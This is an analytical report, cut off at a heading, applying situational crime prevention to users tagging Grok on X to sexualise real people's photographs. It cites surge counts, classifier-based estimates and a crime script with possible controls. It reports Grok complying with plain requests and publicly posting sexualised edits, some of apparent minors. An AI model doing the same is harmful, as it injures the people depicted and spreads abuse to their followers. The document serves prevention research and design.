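# Applying Situational Crime Prevention to Generative AI That Anyone Can Invoke in Public

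## What situational crime prevention is, and how people reach a generative model

Situational crime prevention is an approach in criminology that reduces a specific kind of offence by changing the immediate setting in which people commit it, rather than changing the people themselves. For example, a steering lock makes a car slower to steal.

People also use generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, in particular settings. They reach a model through a button, a chat window or a line of code, and a company decides where to provide that access. On the social network X, for instance, users tagged the built-in model, Grok, under other people's photographs to have the photographs sexualised. Situational prevention deals first with what that arrangement made easy, and only later, if at all, with what was wrong with the users.

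### From offenders to settings

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, studied whether correctional treatment reformed young offenders. The results were discouraging, but the researchers noticed that a boy's chance of running away from a training school depended more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. Ronald Clarke traces the approach to this finding in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997). If staff could prevent misconduct by changing how an institution was run, perhaps shopkeepers, landlords and phone companies could prevent everyday crime in a similar way.

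Most criminologists of the day disagreed. They thought opportunity determined when and where a crime happened, while the causes lay in the offender. On that view, blocking one opportunity only moves the crime elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. In a 2012 retrospective, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, Clarke recalls that he and his colleagues took 22 years to say outright that opportunity is a cause of crime. A comparison from the British Crime Survey helped change their minds. For the same length of time parked, a car in a public car park had 11 times the risk of theft of a car in its owner's driveway, and 225 times that of a car in its owner's garage. Garaged cars surely differ from other cars in other ways too, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by the character of local thieves.

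Clarke defines situational measures by three features. They target a highly specific form of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

Situational crime prevention has to target categories of crime narrower than "burglary". Clarke cites a study by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb of domestic burglary in one British city. Burglars after cash and jewellery worked on foot, mostly in older houses near the centre, while those after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better security at the point of entry suited the first problem. For the second, Poyner and Webb recommended making parking places and roads easier to watch. "AI misuse" is a far broader category than burglary.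 Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person made or shared without their consent) calls for different measures from a chatbot that floods a forum with political falsehoods, even if the same model produces both.

Situational crime prevention rests mainly on two theories. Derek Cornish and Clarke developed the first, the rational choice perspective, in the mid-1980s. In this view, people offend to get ordinary things such as money, status, sex or excitement, and they choose how with whatever time, ability and information they have, which is often not much. Cornish and Clarke borrowed from economics but replaced its equations with decision diagrams, partly because most offenders are nothing like the careful calculators that economists describe. In their account, offenders roughly weigh effort (how hard the offence is to commit), risk (the perceived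 chance of capture and punishment) and reward (what they gain).

They also distinguished becoming willing to commit a certain kind of crime from deciding to go ahead on a particular occasion, which people often treat as a single decision. The first can take months or years and depends on a person's whole life, while the second may take seconds and depends mostly on the immediate situation. Situational measures work mainly on the second decision, which is also the one a product's designer can influence.

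The other theory, routine activity theory, focuses less on the offender's mind. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. They used it to explain why American burglary rose between 1960 and 1970: more homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* counts locks and other security devices as guardians, alongside guards and police.

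Cohen and Felson had face-to-face crimes in mind, so applying their scheme to generative AI means reading its terms more broadly. The target can be a photograph of someone asleep in another country. The guardian might be a moderator, an automatic filter or another user who objects. Clarke later proposed that the theory also include "crime facilitators", the tools that particular crimes depend on, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. A generative model fits that description well. *Unintentional Consequences*, a 2025 study of generative AI in cybercrime, similarly concludes that the technology amplifies existing criminal intent, and that technical fixes will fall short without regulation and organisational risk management to support them.

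### Five strategies, twenty-five techniques

Clarke's first list had twelve techniques under three headings: increase the effort, increase the risks, and reduce the rewards. The 1997 edition added four more under "remove excuses". A 2003 revision by Cornish and Clarke added a fifth heading, "reduce provocations", and brought the total to 25. The physical examples in the following table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, the standard one-page version of the list. The AI examples apply each strategy to an image model.

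| Strategy | Physical example | Generative AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Only accounts that have passed a sign-up check can edit photographs |
| Increase the risks | Identity cards for taxi drivers | The operator ties every request to a verified account and keeps a record |
| Reduce the rewards | Graffiti cleaning | The edited picture goes to the requester alone, so it gains no audience |
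| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | The model does not reply in threads where users are already ganging up on someone |
| Remove excuses | Signatures on customs declarations | A notice before the request states that sexualising a real person without consent breaks the rules |

In situational prevention, risk mainly means the risk of being caught. Offenders in interviews worry more about being caught than about the punishment that follows, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, so situational prevention does not try to change the punishment. A visible sign that someone can trace the request should therefore deter misuse better than a threat of permanent suspension buried in the terms of service, which is a weak measure by itself.

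The same guides list rewards other than money, such as sexual release, excitement, revenge and respect from peers. Flynn, Powell and colleagues, in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite American research on people who had shared intimate images without consent, whose stated reasons ranged from having fun with a friend to "for the upvotes". A model's operator can do little about lust or spite, but it can decide whether the output appears where people can upvote it.

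The headings overlap. A payment requirement raises effort, and it also raises risk because a card usually identifies its holder. The overlap causes little trouble when someone is choosing measures, but it makes it much harder to work out later why a measure worked.

### Why the list grew

Clarke added "remove excuses", one of the two later headings, because offenders consider whether an act is wrong as well as its practical drawbacks. Many people would take small items from an employer but would never mug anyone. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the stock justifications that let people break rules they otherwise accept, such as "it wasn't my fault", "nobody got hurt" and "the victim deserved it". "The image is fake" is a version of "nobody got hurt". Flynn and colleagues note that the same reasoning was the official justification for leaving sexualised deepfakes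 out of the intimate-image laws of England and Wales before new legislation in 2023. A plain rule shown at the moment of the request makes that excuse harder to use.

"Reduce provocations" answers a larger objection. Richard Wortley, studying prisons and pubs, noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in both. He argued that Clarke's scheme took a motivated offender for granted and treated the setting as a passive supplier of chances, when the setting itself can produce the motive. He named four kinds of "precipitator":

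- prompts, such as the sight of other people shoplifting;
- pressures, from friends, bosses or a crowd;
- permissions, which loosen moral restraint;
- provocations, such as frustration or noise.

In Wortley's two-stage model, the setting first makes a person ready to offend, and the person considers what they might gain or lose only after that. Wortley drew up a separate table of sixteen prevention techniques for the first stage and argued that this stage mattered as much as the second.

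Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted many of Wortley's techniques but disputed their importance. Their default offender, the "anti-social predator", arrives ready to commit a crime and considers only the effort, risk and reward involved. A "mundane" offender has scruples but can set them aside if an excuse is available. A "provoked" offender becomes ready to commit a crime in response to something in the setting. Cornish and Clarke thought the provoked type was fairly rare outside places like prisons, where irritations repeat and nobody can leave. They argued that one good opportunity is enough for a motivated offender, whereas most precipitators need many exposures to have any effect. They also worried that the field, which had made progress by ignoring motivation, would return to trying to change it. So they kept one table of techniques,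 moved Wortley's techniques for reducing permissibility mostly into the excuses column, and combined many of the others into a new column for provocations.

A public thread on a social network has features that support both positions. People enter and leave it freely, which favours Cornish and Clarke. But a feed can repeatedly show a user the same sort of request, along with its result and the approval it received, and repetition is one of the conditions under which Cornish and Clarke accept that pressures and provocations matter. It seems likely that some people who tagged a model under a stranger's photograph had not thought of doing so until they saw someone else do it. If so, Wortley's part of the theory deserves more weight for public tagging than it usually gets for car theft. Nobody has measured this, and most of them could have already had the idea when they arrived.

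For design purposes, the three types reduce to opportunistic offenders, who offend because it is easy at that moment, and committed offenders, who will work to find another way. Wortley warns that obtrusive barriers can challenge committed offenders to try harder.

### Offenders who do not calculate

Much of the abuse at issue here is sexual, angry or both, and critics have long doubted that a theory of offenders weighing consequences can handle such acts. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, credits the approach with success against shoplifting and theft from vehicles, but doubts that it suits what he calls expressive crimes, such as rape, drunken assault and gang violence, where emotion and meaning drive the act. He cites an experiment by Exum on alcohol, anger and violent decisions. Exum suggested that the rational choice model might explain only "cool-headed"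 behaviour and fail when people are emotionally charged.

Defenders of situational prevention usually reply that enraged or aroused people are still influenced by how easy an offence is to commit. Clarke points to Caller-ID, which shows the caller's number to the person answering. Obscene calls seem to have fallen substantially after it was introduced in New Jersey. Obscene calling closely resembles abuse through a generative model because it is sexual, happens at a distance and depends on anonymity, and because many people would have thought situational measures could not prevent it.

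The other evidence concerns suicide. Between 1958 and 1977, British gas suppliers replaced a poisonous household gas with a non-poisonous one, mainly to save money. Clarke and Pat Mayhew found that suicides in England and Wales fell by 35% over those years, with little switching to other methods. Suicide is not an offence against another person, so the parallel with crime is limited. But few acts seem more deeply motivated, and removing an easily available method still reduced the number of deaths.

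This reply does not answer Hayward's deeper complaint that situational prevention explains almost nothing about why people want to humiliate someone or why a culture finds it funny. Its narrower claim is that fewer people will act if acting takes more effort. That can be true of sexualised images even if some people persist regardless, and how many would persist is unknown. Flynn and colleagues interviewed fifteen victims and ten Australians who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexualised deepfakes, and urged responses that take account of how easy the images are to create. A sample of ten volunteers from a recruitment company's database cannot show what share of perpetrators would have given up at the first obstacle.

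### Public tags, private chats and APIs

A deployment surface is the place and manner in which a user reaches a model. With public tagging, the user names the model's account in a public post, often in a reply to another person's post, and the model answers in the same thread. Anyone reading the thread can see both the request and the result. If the request involves a photograph, those readers may include the person pictured.

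In a private chat, the user types into a website or app, and other users can't see the conversation. The output stays there unless the user copies it elsewhere. The operator may review the conversation.

An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to the model, usually under a billed account and a secret key. The software can do this with no person present. A business may also build its own app on an API. The model's operator then knows the business but may know nothing about the person who typed the request.

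The same model can be available through all of these at once, with different rules on each. Anyone can also bypass operators' surfaces by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained system, and running it on their own hardware. Any control over this use lies with the sites that host such models, and *Unintentional Consequences* calls for research on how hosts such as Hugging Face could limit misuse without stifling developers.

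An interface-level control limits who may ask, what they may ask, what the user is told or where the output appears. A model-level safeguard changes the model's training, for example by teaching it to decline certain requests or by removing certain pictures from its training data. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model counts as interface-level because it leaves the model unchanged. A change to training applies everywhere the model is used and takes time and testing, whereas an operator can switch off image editing in public replies in an afternoon and leave private chat and the API untouched.

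Situational prevention can include model-level safeguards. One of its 25 techniques is "Control tools/weapons", with "smart" guns among the examples, and a safeguard that stops a model from undressing people in photographs is a fair analogue. Interface-level controls fit better, though, because they change the setting rather than the tool. It is also clearer who is responsible for them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing blames many crime problems on institutions that are unable or unwilling to prevent them, and the company that runs an interface is the institution that set its rules.

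Designers were slow to take this up. The *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) found that the systems it covered gave users little or no warning that a particular request could amount to misuse. It recommended that systems warn users and explain why. Products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the finding is better evidence of early design habits than of current ones.

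### What researchers have tested online

Situational crime prevention has been evaluated extensively offline; Clarke cites a 2009 review of 102 studies. The evidence online is much thinner. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, by Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, reviewed 352 articles from computer science and criminology. Most of the research that applied the approach to cybercrime used only a few of the 25 techniques, and researchers rarely explained how a technique was supposed to reduce the opportunity for a crime.

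A later project reviewed 1,788 articles and matched the controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international standard for information security, to the 25 techniques. Its summary, *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, describes the use of situational prevention against cybercrime as limited. According to the summary, it is hard to tell whether ordinary security controls reduce opportunities for crime, because nobody had mapped them onto crime prevention techniques. A company could therefore comply with the whole standard without knowing whether it has reduced those opportunities.

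*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), from NSCR, the Dutch institute for the study of crime, is the strictest and shortest review. It included only studies that measured offending before and after an intervention and compared the results with those of a similar group that did not receive it. The only studies that qualified were experiments with warning banners. In most of them, researchers set up decoy computers, waited for intruders, and randomly assigned each intruder to a deterrent message, a neutral message or, in some cases, no message.

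Some banners reduced the number of intrusions, repeat intrusions or commands typed, and others had no effect, though banners appeared to shorten the time intruders stayed. In an experiment on a decoy site advertising barely legal pornography, a deterrent message halved visits. Another set of messages was aimed at young people tempted to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and attacks that had been rising levelled off over the same period. The pornography experiment is the closest to the misuse of image models because it concerns sexual motives and a decision made in seconds. But it is only one experiment, and it tested people looking for existing material. Someone who tags a model under a photograph is using a named account, often with other people watching, to ask for new material about a person they may know.

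## Describing the abuse first: image editing by public tag on X

The usual labels for abuse with image models are too broad for situational prevention. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, uses one term for making or distributing such images without consent and for threatening to do either to get money. But a blackmailer has to contact the victim and collect a payment, steps that someone who wants to amuse his followers doesn't take.

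In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish distinguished several levels at which one can describe a crime. One of his examples narrows from theft of property to robbery, then to robbery from a person, and finally to subway mugging, which he calls a "track". He advised starting with one real instance, finding out how the offender did it, adding similar instances, and generalising late. He thought even a track should stay tentative, since offenders change their techniques quickly.

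The abuse begins when a user sees a photograph of a real person in someone else's post on X. The user replies to the post, tags Grok's account and asks for a change that sexualises the person. Grok then posts the altered picture in the same thread.

That description leaves out other uses of Grok that would each need their own, such as generating sexual images in its separate app, creating images of people who do not exist, editing photographs of oneself or making extremist propaganda. But people normally called on Grok by replying under another person's post. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were under somebody else's post. The figures cover every use of Grok, including harmless questions,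 not only abuse.

### How to write a crime script

A crime script is a list of the steps an offender must complete. Cornish took the idea from cognitive scientists, who had used it to explain how people know what to do in familiar situations. Their favourite example was a restaurant, where a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Crimes also have routines, and an offender who fails at one step may not reach the next.

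The best short guide is the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end*, which reproduces Cornish's seven-step script for joyriding. The thief gets tools and perhaps a partner, enters a car park, loiters without attracting attention, picks a suitable car, breaks in and starts it, drives out, and later abandons or burns it. Only one of the seven steps covers taking the car, which the law treats as the crime. The guide lists possible responses to each step. Barriers and attendants make it harder to enter the car park, cameras or patrols discourage loitering, an immobiliser stops the car from starting, and police can watch the places where thieves dump cars.

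Cornish recommended starting from a standard set of scenes rather than from whatever offenders or police happen to report. Any scene left blank is then a visible gap in the evidence, and in his experience these gaps tend to concern preparation and aftermath. This approach is useful for studying AI misuse, where most attention goes to the prompt and the picture.

He also wanted the analyst to identify the motive correctly, even though situational prevention does not try to change it. Stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for export begin in much the same way but call for different measures. A person who tags Grok under a photograph might want to humiliate the person pictured, entertain others in the thread, or obtain a sexual image for private use. The steps are nearly identical, but sending the picture only to the requester would defeat the first two purposes and not the third.

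### From four steps to one reply

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how people used to make non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery. They acquired a tool, usually a dedicated "nudifier" app or website or a specially adapted model. They then obtained a photograph of the target, uploaded it and generated the image in private. Each step took some effort, and publishing the image was a separate step, with a gap between the two.

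That gap gave a person time to reconsider. It also meant that many people could make images and never publish them, and that anyone who did publish one had to use a site whose owner might object.

The older script had already begun to lose steps before Grok. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a room on the messaging service Telegram with more than 220,000 participants, where a bot returned a sexualised image five to seven seconds after someone uploaded a photograph of a woman. Participants no longer had to search for a tool and needed almost no skill, but they still had to find the room and supply a photograph. The same history recounts a 2021 case in which a middle school student did not know how to make such images, so he first paid someone else for images of two girls. He then learned the technique, made 177 images himself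 and sold them in chatrooms.

Public tagging removed most of the remaining effort. Grok is part of the social network, so anyone with an account already has it. The photograph is usually in the post above, or the user attaches one to the reply. Grok's answer is itself a public post, so producing the image also distributes it, to an audience that includes the target's own followers. Fontana and colleagues say the four steps have become one.

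The abuse takes slightly more than one step. The user still has to choose a person and word a request, and many come back to ask for a further change. A control can act at each of these points, but a designer who thinks of the abuse as a single click may overlook them. Still, it is much quicker than the older script. Someone could go from having no intention of sexualising a stranger to having done so in public in less than a minute, without leaving the page.

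Cornish noted that waiters help a diner through each step of the restaurant script, whereas an offender following a crime script works in surroundings that other people have made hostile, and most of a criminal's skill consists of getting past obstacles. In late December 2025, Grok was more like the restaurant. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that plain requests worked, so users did not need to circumvent anything. An offence that requires no skill is open to people with no criminal experience, who are likely to include the opportunistic offenders whom situational measures affect most.

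The visibility of a public request should have deterred users by making them more afraid of being caught. It evidently did not deter them enough, perhaps because being seen carries little risk when nobody expects a penalty, and some users wanted to be seen.

### How the surge unfolded

Users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs before the well-known episode at the turn of the year. AI Forensics dates the growth of such requests on X to the months after August 2025, when xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, introduced an adult-content mode on Grok's own website. Requests escalated throughout December.

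In late December, X added an "Edit Image" button. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how it worked. A user moved the pointer over any picture on X, clicked an icon in the corner and typed the change they wanted, and Grok returned the result in seconds. X did not notify the person whose picture it was. The feature was on by default, with no way to opt out. X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted it on 25 December with a video of a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple.

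Before X added the edit button in December, its mobile app had offered a similar feature since at least April 2025, in a menu that appeared when a user pressed and held an image, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). The button mainly made editing easier to find and brought it to the web. This is relevant to a theory about opportunity, because the less visible version had existed for eight months without leading to abuse on the same scale. The features were also free at first, with daily limits, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes.

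Users can reach the same model through the button or the public tag, and most accounts of the surge don't distinguish between the two. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported a surge of complaints after the button appeared. But many of the requests people complained about were typed replies that tagged Grok. Users may have learned from the button that Grok could edit any picture, then asked for edits in whichever way they found easiest.

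On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images posted by Grok's account in the nine days before. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. The daily number reached nearly 600,000, according to a chart caption in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a syndicated version of the same investigation.

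These are counts of all images, including innocent ones. They came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X.

It is unclear how much of the increase Musk caused. His own picture was not an instance of the abuse, because he had consented to it. But it showed tens of millions of people what the tool would do, and because the joke came from the owner, it strongly hinted at what he would tolerate. In Wortley's terms, it was both a prompt and a permission. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) says that Musk played into the trend and promoted it, which implies that it had already started.

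The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the total from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million images. Subtracting the Times total leaves between 100,000 and a little over 200,000 for 29 and 30 December. This estimate is rough because the two totals come from separate counts. If it is close, those two days accounted for at least a third of the images from the nine days before Musk's post. The increase had begun before his post, which probably accelerated it. Press coverage, the holidays and the sight of other people's requests all came in the same week, and no study has separated their effects.

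Conger and colleagues report that on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over four days that month had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images. Whether or not they drove the traffic, X was benefiting from it at the time, and X was also the institution best placed to change the setting.

On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The pace stayed high. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that, over 24 hours in the following days, the researcher Genevieve Oh identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account. X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced limits on edits of real people on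 14 January.

### Estimating how many images were sexualised

Counting Grok's images is fairly simple because its account posts them publicly. Deciding which ones are sexualised requires a definition and a way to apply it to millions of images. Three organisations did this in January 2026, each using AI models to classify the images.

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and a second classified those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. Applying that share to the full nine days from 31 December to 8 January gives 1.8 million images, provided the first and last days resembled the week between them. The estimate is deliberately conservative, and it leaves out men and any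 child whom the first model did not classify as a woman.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a smaller sample and a broader definition. Researchers drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million. They counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation; a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or sexual fluids. An AI tool labelled 12,995 images (65% of the sample) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The tool's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 95%.

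In the same sample, the researchers found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, after checking by hand that each person was clearly under 18. Scaled up to all the images the account published in those eleven days, that gives about 23,000. Because the estimate rests on 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for errors in judging age.

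Bouchaud's report for AI Forensics came out first, on 5 January, and covers an earlier period. Besides the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, it draws on 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users. A Google model recorded whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model found minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 2% of the 20,000 images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed young or very young girls and women in minimal attire.

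Only 6% of the images showed a public figure whom the model recognised. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. One thread in the report shows how an offender could notice a target. A teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok. Her post showed everyone in the thread both the picture and how to have it altered. Other users then replied with sexual and degrading requests about the same picture, and Grok complied.

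Bouchaud also estimated the gender of users who requested images. Of these users, 30.2% had a face in their profile picture, and software classified 83.1% of those faces as male. First names, where users gave one, produced almost the same figure. The later policy brief reports that 83% of requesters appeared male, although about seven in ten showed no face. The brief also describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, whereas the original report found that at least a quarter of them were.

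These estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, so they cannot be compared to show a trend. In all of them, a large share of what Grok posted in those days was sexualised, but none shows how much of it was abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so its estimate of 3 million could include pictures of invented people, pictures that users made of themselves, and photographs that already showed someone in swimwear.

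*Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), started from the requests. It examined 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women, nearly all of them sexualised. But because every request in the collection was abusive, the analysis cannot show how common such requests were. To measure the track described above, someone had to look at the request, the original photograph and the result together, in a sample that included innocent conversations.

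### What continued after January

Fontana and colleagues described the abuse in a study conducted after X had introduced its payment and content limits. They first applied to X for data under the Digital Services Act, the European law that lets researchers request public data from large platforms. When X refused, they set up ten accounts to collect the data themselves. At random times each day, the accounts visited the page listing Grok's replies and recorded the twenty or so most recent conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

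The dataset contains 2,039,067 conversations, comprising 5.9 million posts, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026. It approximates a random sample of Grok's public activity but is not a complete record of it. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations. The images were no longer available in 1,436 of those, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse.

Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5, an open-source model, to process each conversation, compare the pictures, and classify whether the user had explicitly asked for intimate or sexualised imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 cases as meeting both criteria. One researcher then reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, rejecting more than two in five. The team used a single reviewer to limit the number of people exposed to the material.

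The confirmed cases amount to 3.05% of the conversations. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so that person may have consented. Excluding them leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94% of the conversations. Neither count shows whether the people pictured consented, because anyone can write "me" or "her" about any photograph.

The true share may have been somewhat higher. Three of the researchers tested the model by independently labelling 200 conversations. It had missed very few true cases, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that missed cases are probably limited. But the model had flagged half of the test conversations, whereas in the full collection it flagged only 2,643 and left about 47,400 unflagged. If it wrongly passed over just one in 200 of the unflagged conversations, that would add about 240 cases to the 1,526. Abusive images may also be overrepresented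 among the missing ones, because users or moderators probably deleted some of these and had more reason to delete abusive images than harmless ones. Even if all 1,436 missing images were abusive, however, the share would rise only to about 5.8%.

The judgement is also difficult. The three researchers agreed substantially but far from perfectly, scoring about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the person was the same before and after the edit, and whether a change made the image intimate. A moderator or an automatic filter would have to judge the same borderline cases in less time.

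The 3% share comes to about 41 confirmed cases a day in the sample alone, and the sample covered an unknown fraction of Grok's public output. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, which suggests the abuse was more than a burst of curiosity. On most days the share stayed in the low single digits, with a few days above 4% and one slightly above 6%.

**What users asked for.** Fontana and colleagues had another language model group summaries of the conversations into recurring types of request, then score every conversation against each type. Three-quarters of the conversations fit at least two types. Users most often asked to make clothing more revealing (60.4% of conversations), put the person in a sexualised outfit (54.1%), or remove clothes or otherwise increase nudity (42.2%). Less often, they asked to change the person's pose, body or face, the material of the clothes, or the scene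 around them.

Only 5.2% of the sample involved replacing clothes with swimwear, the request most associated with the January surge. X's new limits had named bikinis, so users may have changed their requests in response, but there is no comparable sample from before the limits to check this against.

The more important finding for a designer is that many of the requests would look harmless in isolation. Asking an image editor to shorten a hem is normal. It becomes abuse because of whose photograph it is, what else the user has asked for and what the result looks like. A filter that checks only the words of the latest request will miss much of this abuse. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation and its images before Grok publishes anything.

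Most cases (85.9%) had a single target. The model classified 80.9% of targets as feminine in appearance and the rest as masculine. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. Politicians and adult performers made up smaller shares, and a large group fell under "other".

The figures for public roles deserve little weight. When two people checked a sample, the model had assigned the correct role only 52% of the time, often confusing private individuals with content creators. Its count of targets and its classification of their appearance were far more accurate, at 96% and 99.5%. The abuse does seem to have been spread across many people. The two targets the model named most often appeared in just 28 conversations each. Musk was also among the most frequent targets. A list of protected celebrities would therefore have covered only part of the problem,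 and the people left off it would generally have had less help getting a picture removed.

**How many users were responsible.** The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the 19,998 who had asked Grok for any image. Of the 839 users, 669 appeared once, and the other 170 accounted for 857 cases (56.2%). Nine users were responsible for 309 cases, about 34 each in 37 days. The true share of repeat users is probably larger, because the sample included only some of Grok's conversations and may have missed other requests from people who appear once.

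The 170 repeat requesters may have kept asking because it remained easy, and the study did not observe what anyone did when Grok refused. The counts therefore don't establish that these requesters were committed offenders or that the 669 one-time requesters were opportunistic ones. They do provide a rough ceiling on what banning requesters, a popular remedy, could achieve. If X had permanently removed every requester immediately after their first case in the sample, and none had returned with a new account, that would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 were first cases, which only a control that acts before or during the request could have stopped.

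These findings describe public conversations after the January limits. The study does not cover private use of Grok, copies shared elsewhere or the targets' experiences. Abuse of this kind persisted at a measurable rate with the limits in place, but the study cannot show whether they had reduced it.

### The finished script

The table below follows the layout of the joyriding script. The second column gives the older route, for comparison. The last column lists possible controls for each stage, regardless of whether X has used them or whether they would work.

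| Stage | Older script | Public tagging on X | Where a control could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Find a nudifier app, website or model, and perhaps pay for it | Have an account that can ask Grok for images | Payment, identity or account-age checks before anyone can edit images |
| Entering the setting | Open the tool in private | Scroll through a feed that may show other people's requests and results | Keep abusive requests and results out of feeds and recommendations |
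| Selecting a target | Obtain a photograph and upload it | Pick a photograph in someone's post, or attach one to a reply | A setting that stops other people from editing one's pictures; a notice to the person who posted them |
| Making the request | Choose options or type instructions | Reply, tag Grok and describe the change | A warning before sending; a rate limit; a check of the words, photograph and thread together |
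| Generating the image | Wait for a private result | Wait a few seconds for Grok | Refusal by the model; a check of the finished image before publication |
| Publishing the image | Choose a site or group and upload the result | No action: Grok publishes it in the thread | Private delivery to the requester; a delay for review; no image replies in public threads |
| Repeating | Run the tool again | Ask for a further change, or move on to another photograph | Limits for each user, thread and target; suspension |
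| Aftermath | Collect reactions or money, or keep the image; the target may never find out | Collect likes and replies, often where the target can see them | Fast removal; a reporting route for the target; penalties for the requester |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Bouchaud's data on replies support the account of how users reached a target, and the Fontana study covers requests and repetition in detail. The second row is mostly inference, since nobody has measured how many users got the idea from their feeds. Hiding the results would spare the targets an audience in either case, but it would prevent further requests only if most users got the idea that way.

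Evidence on the aftermath comes mainly from the targets' side. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a sexualised image of herself on 5 January: "Immediately delete this." Under the older script she might never have seen the picture, but on X both she and her followers saw it, and she had to object in public to get it taken down. Bouchaud found most of the material from late December still online in early January. Requesters faced consequences slowly, if at all. According to Techdirt, xAI sued one of its own users over such images in July 2026, while it was itself facing a lawsuit about them. A delay of half a year probably weakens any deterrent effect on people who decide to make a request within seconds.

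The largest change is in the publishing row. In the older script, the offender had to decide separately to publish the image. On X, the operator's software publishes it automatically, so by the time a user sees the result and has doubts, it is already public. The operator also has the most freedom at this step, since it can change where Grok's pictures go without judging anyone's request.

Responsibility for preventing the abuse has also shifted. An app store, a payment company, a web host and a social network could each interrupt the older script, but none of them controlled all of it. On X, one company controls every step from the account to the published reply. Without negotiating with anyone else, it can place several weak controls along the script so that their effects add up, which Cornish called "in-depth" prevention. But if it does nothing, no other company can intervene between the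 request and the publication of the image.

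## Comparing public tagging, private chat and API access

Someone who wants a sexualised picture of a colleague could tag a model in public, open a private chat or send the request through an API. Even if the model is the same, the setting changes the effort, perceived risk, reward, provocations and excuses, so these five factors are a convenient way to compare the three settings. High effort and perceived risk discourage an offence, while high reward, provocation and excuse encourage it.

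### How much skill misuse takes

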